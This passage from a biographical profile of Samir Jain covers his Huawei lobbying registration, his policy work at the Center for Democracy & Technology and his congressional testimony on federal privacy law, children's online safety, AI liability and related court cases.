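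On 27 March 2019 Jain notified Congress that he was registering to lobby for Huawei. The company had not registered any lobbyists since 2012, according to a Bloomberg report in Caixin, *Huawei Lobbying Outlays Hit Record With Hire of Trump Fundraiser* (2019). The Washington Examiner's *Huawei’s latest advocate?*, a critical commentary, quoted his disclosure, which listed foreign investment, government purchasing and security matters under the National Defense Authorization Act. That law barred the government from buying Huawei's products, and earlier that month Huawei had sued to overturn the ban.

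In mid-April President Trump tweeted that the hiring was "not good, or acceptable!" Enjeti's *Obama cybersecurity official* reported that Nate Snyder, a former homeland security official under Obama, called it "a problem" from a national security perspective. Snyder's objection is harder than Trump's to dismiss as partisan, because he and Jain had served in the same administration. Critics could also point to Jain's past supervision of security reviews of telecommunications licences, though none of them showed that he had handled a Huawei matter in government. The Justice Department made a more specific objection to James Cole, a former deputy attorney general who was defending Huawei in court. It tried to disqualify him because he had worked on Huawei-related investigations at the department, the Washington Examiner's *Top Obama officials aid Chinese firm targeted by Trump order* reported.

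Registered lobbying for a foreign client is lawful and common. Even the critical commentary accepted that it was not a problem in itself, and Caixin's *As U.S. Pressure Grows, So Do Chinese Firms’ Lobbying Expenses* (2019) described similar hiring by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the drone maker DJI. Lobbyists list senior government posts from the previous twenty years on the registration form, as the Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Lobbying Registration* (2021), another lawyer's filing for Huawei, shows. The law requires former officials to disclose these posts but does not bar them all from lobbying. Snyder, however, was questioning Jain's choice of client, which is a matter of judgment rather than legality.

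The fees seem to have been modest. The Washington Free Beacon later reported, using ProPublica data, that Jones Day had received at least $60,000 from Huawei since March 2019. By comparison, Huawei paid Michael Esposito, a fundraiser for Trump, about $1.7 million in a single quarter of 2019. The reports give no end date for Jain's work, which presumably stopped by the time he joined CDT around January 2021. Jain did not answer the Free Beacon's questions in 2019 or for its later article, and Jones Day did not immediately respond to Enjeti.

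## Testimony and CDT documents: the work of the vice president of policy

Jain joined CDT around January 2021. As vice president of policy, he argues for the organisation's own positions instead of a client's. He leads its advocacy, oversees its strategy and represents it in public. According to his International Institute of Communications biography, he also manages its core policy teams "in conjunction with its CEO".

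### How CDT divides the work

The biography doesn't explain how Jain and CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, divide management of the teams, but Givens makes some of the prominent public appearances herself. *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (Givens, 2026) addressed the effects of artificial intelligence on workers and students. According to CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter*, she told the House committee that AI systems should be lawful and fit for their purpose, and that enforcing the law depends on functioning federal agencies.

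Specialists under Givens and Jain work on privacy, AI governance, free expression, government surveillance, elections, children's safety online and the use of technology in schools and public benefits. They speak to Congress too:

| Date | Speaker | Body | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2023 | Samir Jain | Senate AI Insight Forum | Privacy and liability |
| 17 April 2024 | Samir Jain | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | Consumer privacy and children's safety |
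| 2024 | Jake Laperruque | House Homeland Security Committee | AI and national security |
| 5 June 2025 | Greg Nojeim | House Judiciary Committee | Encryption and cross-border data agreements |
| 14 January 2026 | Alexandra Reeve Givens | House Education and Workforce Committee | AI at work and in schools |

Jain had worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council and on international talks at the Justice Department, so he would have been suited to the sessions Laperruque and Nojeim took. CDT apparently lets the people who lead its work on a subject speak on it. Its publications are therefore a poor guide to what Jain has said, even though he helps set the agenda behind them.

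He was still at CDT in September 2025, when a Supreme Court brief listed him among its lawyers without giving his title.

### Why Jain wanted a federal privacy law

The United States has privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records and credit reports, but no general privacy law. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a general bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the House floor. A senior House Republican and a senior Senate Democrat released a draft of the next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), on 7 April 2024, and Jain testified on it ten days later.

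Jain first argued that relying on consent does not work. Companies usually publish a privacy policy and treat anyone who uses the service as having agreed to it. He called this a fiction, because reading every policy a person encounters in a year would take hundreds of hours. Even someone who read them all would usually have to accept the terms or go without the service. This second problem matters more, because shorter policies would solve the first but leave people with the same choice.

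His alternative was data minimization, which limits what a company may collect whether or not the customer has clicked "agree". Under APRA, a company would have had to show that its use of data was "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to providing what the customer had asked for, or that it served another purpose listed in the bill. Passing on sensitive data would also have required the customer's express consent, and genetic and biometric data had even stricter limits. For example, a weather app could have used a phone's location to give a forecast, but it would have needed a separate legal ground to keep a year of locations or sell them.

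The strength of such a rule depends on which other purposes it lists and who decides what is "necessary". A company can describe its product so broadly that a "personalised" service appears to need a profile of each customer. Jain recognised a similar problem in the draft's advertising rules. They treated an advertisement differently depending on whether a company matched it to the page, to its own data about the viewer or to data from elsewhere, but the draft did not define these categories.

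He also cited polls, including one in which 92 percent of voters wanted a federal privacy law. That poll came from Privacy for America, a coalition of advertising trade groups that wanted a single national law on terms its members could accept. It is good evidence that the idea was popular, but it doesn't show that voters preferred Jain's version to the advertisers'. A Pew Research Center survey was more directly relevant to his argument, with 81 percent saying they had little control over the data companies collected.

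In his view, AI made the matter more urgent because it gave companies another reason to collect data before they knew how they would use it. He also warned that chatbots can memorise personal details from their training data and repeat them to strangers. He cited *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, telephone numbers and email addresses from an early OpenAI model. People also reveal more to a chatbot than in a search box, especially about their health.

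The draft would also have barred companies from using data in ways that discriminate by race, sex, religion or disability. It would have required large companies to explain what their algorithms were for and how they had tried to prevent harm. Jain connected these provisions to automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

### Data brokers and foreign governments

Data brokers buy personal information from apps, shops and other companies, combine it and sell it. Most people whose information they sell have never heard of them. Jain told the subcommittee that brokers had sorted people into marketing lists with names such as "Suffering Seniors" and had sold data on members of the armed forces. Carmakers had supplied records of people's driving that ended up with insurers.

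Jain's national security argument was based on how easy the data is to buy, since a foreign government does not need to hack a company if a broker will sell it the same information. He said that adversaries could use the data to train AI models and to target particular Americans with disinformation. He also made a diplomatic argument, that the United States could hardly offer the world a model for regulating technology while it lacked a basic law that China and Europe already had.

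Congress dealt with part of this problem a week later. On 24 April 2024 President Biden signed a package that barred data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies they control. It also required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see the app banned. The broker ban is much narrower than the data minimization Jain wanted, which would have left brokers with less data to sell. They can still collect the data and sell it in the United States, where a buyer may pass it on.

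CDT opposed the TikTok part. It joined the ACLU's *Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2024) in asking the Supreme Court to rule for TikTok and its users. The Court upheld the law in January 2025. The brief came from eight organisations jointly, so it is evidence of CDT's position and not of Jain's own reasoning.

American agencies also buy data from brokers, and Jain objected that this let police and intelligence services obtain records that would otherwise require a warrant or other legal process. He asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped these purchases. The House passed it 219 to 199 that same day, but the Senate never voted on it. Jain also wanted APRA to cover companies that handle data for government bodies. The draft exempted them completely, so it would not have applied to a broker's work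 as a government contractor.

He asked for two more changes to the rules on brokers. The draft let people tell all registered brokers at once to stop collecting their data, but they had to ask each broker separately to delete existing data. Jain wanted a single request to cover deletion as well, as in California. He also objected to exempting credit reporting agencies from the "do not collect" request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was then considering whether to class many data brokers as credit reporting agencies. That would have put them under stricter credit rules but also exempted them from APRA's "do not collect" request. The bureau proposed such a rule in December 2024 and withdrew it in May 2025.

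### Private lawsuits and state laws

The two hardest disputes over federal privacy bills have been whether individuals may sue and whether the federal law should replace state ones. Jain supported letting individuals sue. He also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to enforce the law, but said they could never keep up with the whole data economy. He argued that people should be able to go to court when officials lack "the resources or desire" to act for them, as they already can under civil rights and consumer protection laws. He also expected the threat of lawsuits to make companies more careful.

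Business groups answer that lawsuits benefit lawyers more than customers and can punish minor violations far too harshly. Their best example is Illinois, where a 2008 law lets people sue over the collection of fingerprints and face scans for $1,000 or more per violation. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could be liable for every scan of an employee's finger. The company estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion, although nobody had shown that the scans had been misused.

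The Illinois case is a strong argument against fixed damages for each violation, but a weaker one against private lawsuits in general. Illinois changed its law in 2024 to allow only one recovery per person. APRA mostly limited people to compensation for actual losses, which removes much of the danger White Castle faced but also much of the deterrent, because a person whose location data has been sold may find it hard to prove a financial loss.

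Jain urged members of Congress not to let "short-term dissatisfaction" with the FTC affect their judgment of the law. His argument about officials who lack the desire to act has become stronger since March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members. A law that relied on the FTC alone would now depend heavily on one administration's priorities.

Businesses argue that a company with customers across the country needs one set of privacy rules. By April 2024, more than a dozen states had general privacy laws, with different definitions and rights. A large company can pay lawyers to keep track of them, but a small one may struggle. APRA would have replaced most of these laws. California's privacy regulator objected that Congress should set a minimum and let states go further, because states can respond to new technology faster than Congress.

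In his prepared statement, Jain did not argue for or against overriding state laws. He wrote that a federal law would "create certainty for businesses", which is the companies' own argument, and he called APRA's framework sound although the draft would have overridden state laws. Most likely, CDT could accept the loss of state laws in return for strong federal protections, but the statement does not say so.

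### Children's safety and age checks

The hearing also covered the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would have required online services to take reasonable care in their design to prevent harms such as eating disorders and suicidal behavior among minors. Jain called the bill "well-intentioned" but feared that it would let officials decide what teenagers may read. Researchers disagree about which online material harms young people, so an official enforcing the bill would have to make choices that are often political. Jain was most concerned about teenagers with abusive or controlling parents, who may need private access to information and help.

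KOSA's supporters reply that the bill regulates features such as automatic recommendations, not speech, and that a teenager could still search for anything. In February 2024, its sponsors also tried to address the objection about political enforcement by removing state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care, leaving that to the FTC. This reduced the number of officials who could misuse the power, but a service deciding which recommendations might worsen an eating disorder would still have to judge the posts' content. A cautious company might hide advice on recovery along with material that promotes starvation. The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

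Jain objected to broad age checks on more practical grounds. A site can't tell which users are children without checking everyone, so adults must prove their age too. They may have to give a driving licence to a company that would otherwise never have seen it. Many young people have no such document, and immigrants and people on low incomes are less likely to have a current one. He noticed that APRA could push companies toward age checks, because it made them liable for mishandling a minor's data even if they did not know the user was a minor. He proposed returning to the 2022 bill's approach, under which a company's duties depended on what it knew about the user's age.

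He also argued that age checks raise constitutional problems, citing *Reno v. ACLU*, a 1997 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on indecent material online. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The decision concerned sites with a large share of sexual material, so Jain's point may still hold for social media and general websites.

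CDT has since done research with 45 teenagers and parents, who valued flexibility and wanted services to respect how different families work, according to its November newsletter (CDT, 2025). The sample is too small to represent American families, but the findings suggest why a single legal rule might suit few of them.

### What became of the bill

A House subcommittee approved APRA in May 2024. In June, its sponsors removed the sections on discrimination and algorithms to win Republican support. This took out one of the elements Jain had described as critical, and civil rights groups turned against the bill. House Republican leaders still opposed it. On 27 June the full committee cancelled its vote shortly before the meeting was due to start, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

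The next major proposal, the SECURE Data Act, was further from Jain's position. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it in April 2026. A statement in ITIF's *News Room* welcomed it as a national framework. Eric Null, who directs CDT's privacy project, objected that the bill's data minimization rule would limit companies only to the purposes they disclose in their own privacy policies, according to Tech Policy Press' *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

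Null's objection is the same one Jain made to consent in 2024. If a company can collect anything it mentions in its policy, the customer again has to read the policy and decide whether to leave. Both bills used the term "data minimization", but APRA restricted what companies could do, while the newer bill mainly required them to describe it. Consumer groups also complained that the newer bill would replace stronger state laws. In November 2026 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, and *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) listed one among the priorities for legislators after the midterm elections.

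### AI and liability at the Senate forum

Jain had set out his views on AI more fully five months before the House hearing, at one of the closed forums that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer organised in 2023 to prepare senators for AI legislation. He told the senators that a general privacy law was the most important step Congress could take on AI and privacy, and that if Congress could not pass one, any AI bill should include the main protections of such a law.

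Some of his examples showed how the use of ordinary data can harm people. Xerox had found that employees with long commutes were more likely to quit. It decided not to screen applicants by commuting time, because those employees tended to live in poorer neighborhoods and the screening would have discriminated against them. A hiring system could find the same pattern and apply it without anyone noticing. Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs of faces from the Internet and built a system that could identify almost anyone, without the consent of the people pictured.

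Consent also works badly for training data because, if some groups are less likely than others to agree, a model trained only on willing people's data will represent those groups poorly. Jain therefore wanted developers to be responsible for leaving out sources full of personal details, removing items such as Social Security numbers, and considering artificial data that imitates the patterns of real records. He also suggested differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person.

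They should also test for leaks. He gave the example of a model that recommends treatments for HIV. An attacker who worked out that a person's records were in its training data would learn that the person probably had the virus, even if the model never printed a name.

These methods have drawbacks, some of which Jain acknowledged. He said tools for removing personal details work best on common formats and widely spoken languages. Differential privacy usually makes a model less accurate, and the loss can be greatest for groups that are rare in the data, which conflicts with his wish for representative training data. Data minimization is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because a developer can rarely say which of a billion documents a chatbot needs.

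Jain said laws against discrimination, fraud and defamation already apply when someone uses AI, and he did not ask for an entirely new liability system. But victims may not know that a company used AI, he said, and some AI companies can argue that older laws don't cover them. Several companies may also share responsibility, since one may assemble the data, another train the model, a third build a chatbot on it and a fourth offer it to the public. He suggested looking at what caused the harm and who was best placed to prevent it, which is a reasonable principle but would leave much to the courts. He did not address whether Section 230, which he had defended for years, protects a company from liability for what its chatbot writes.

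In an interview for *Biden Executive Order Proposes Government Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Jain also discussed how regulation could serve the public interest. The interview was about President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### State AI laws and the Cox case

After the dispute over state privacy laws, a similar one arose in 2025 over state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband funding. In its June newsletter, CDT (2025) said that no version was acceptable, because Congress had passed no general protections of its own and the ban would leave people with none. Null argued that states should not have to choose between Internet access and protection from AI.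 In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 called for a national framework and, until one existed, for action against the states' "most onerous and excessive laws", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). The order again used federal money as pressure. Departments were to consider whether they could deny certain grants to states whose AI laws conflicted with the president's goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

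The administration argues, much as businesses do about privacy, that fifty sets of rules slow down companies that operate nationally. But APRA offered people federal rights in place of state ones, whereas the moratorium and the order offered no comparable federal protections. CDT could therefore support APRA's framework in 2024 and oppose the AI moratorium a year later without contradicting itself.

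Jain's name appears on *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2025), a filing about copyright and free expression by the ACLU, its Virginia affiliate and CDT in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an Internet provider, for not cutting off customers accused of downloading pirated music, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Zeran*, threw out that sum but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the piracy. Section 230 did not protect Cox because it does not cover intellectual property claims.

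The brief argued, much as Jain's firm had for AOL in 1997, that a provider facing liability will err on the side of caution, in this case by cutting off anyone accused of infringement. A whole household, hotel or library could lose internet access because one person had shared a song. According to the ACLU's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the brief asked the Court to apply the test from *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case in which the Court refused to hold Twitter responsible for a terrorist attack merely because the terrorists' organisation used its service.

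The record companies replied that Cox had received repeated notices about particular customers and had kept them on because they paid their bills. A provider that never has to act on such notices has little reason to discourage piracy. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for Cox and limited providers' liability for their customers' infringement (ACLU, 2026). The ACLU credited three copyright scholars, Rebecca Tushnet, Mark Lemley and Christopher Sprigman, with writing the brief. Jain and his colleague Kate Ruane had signed it as CDT's lawyers.
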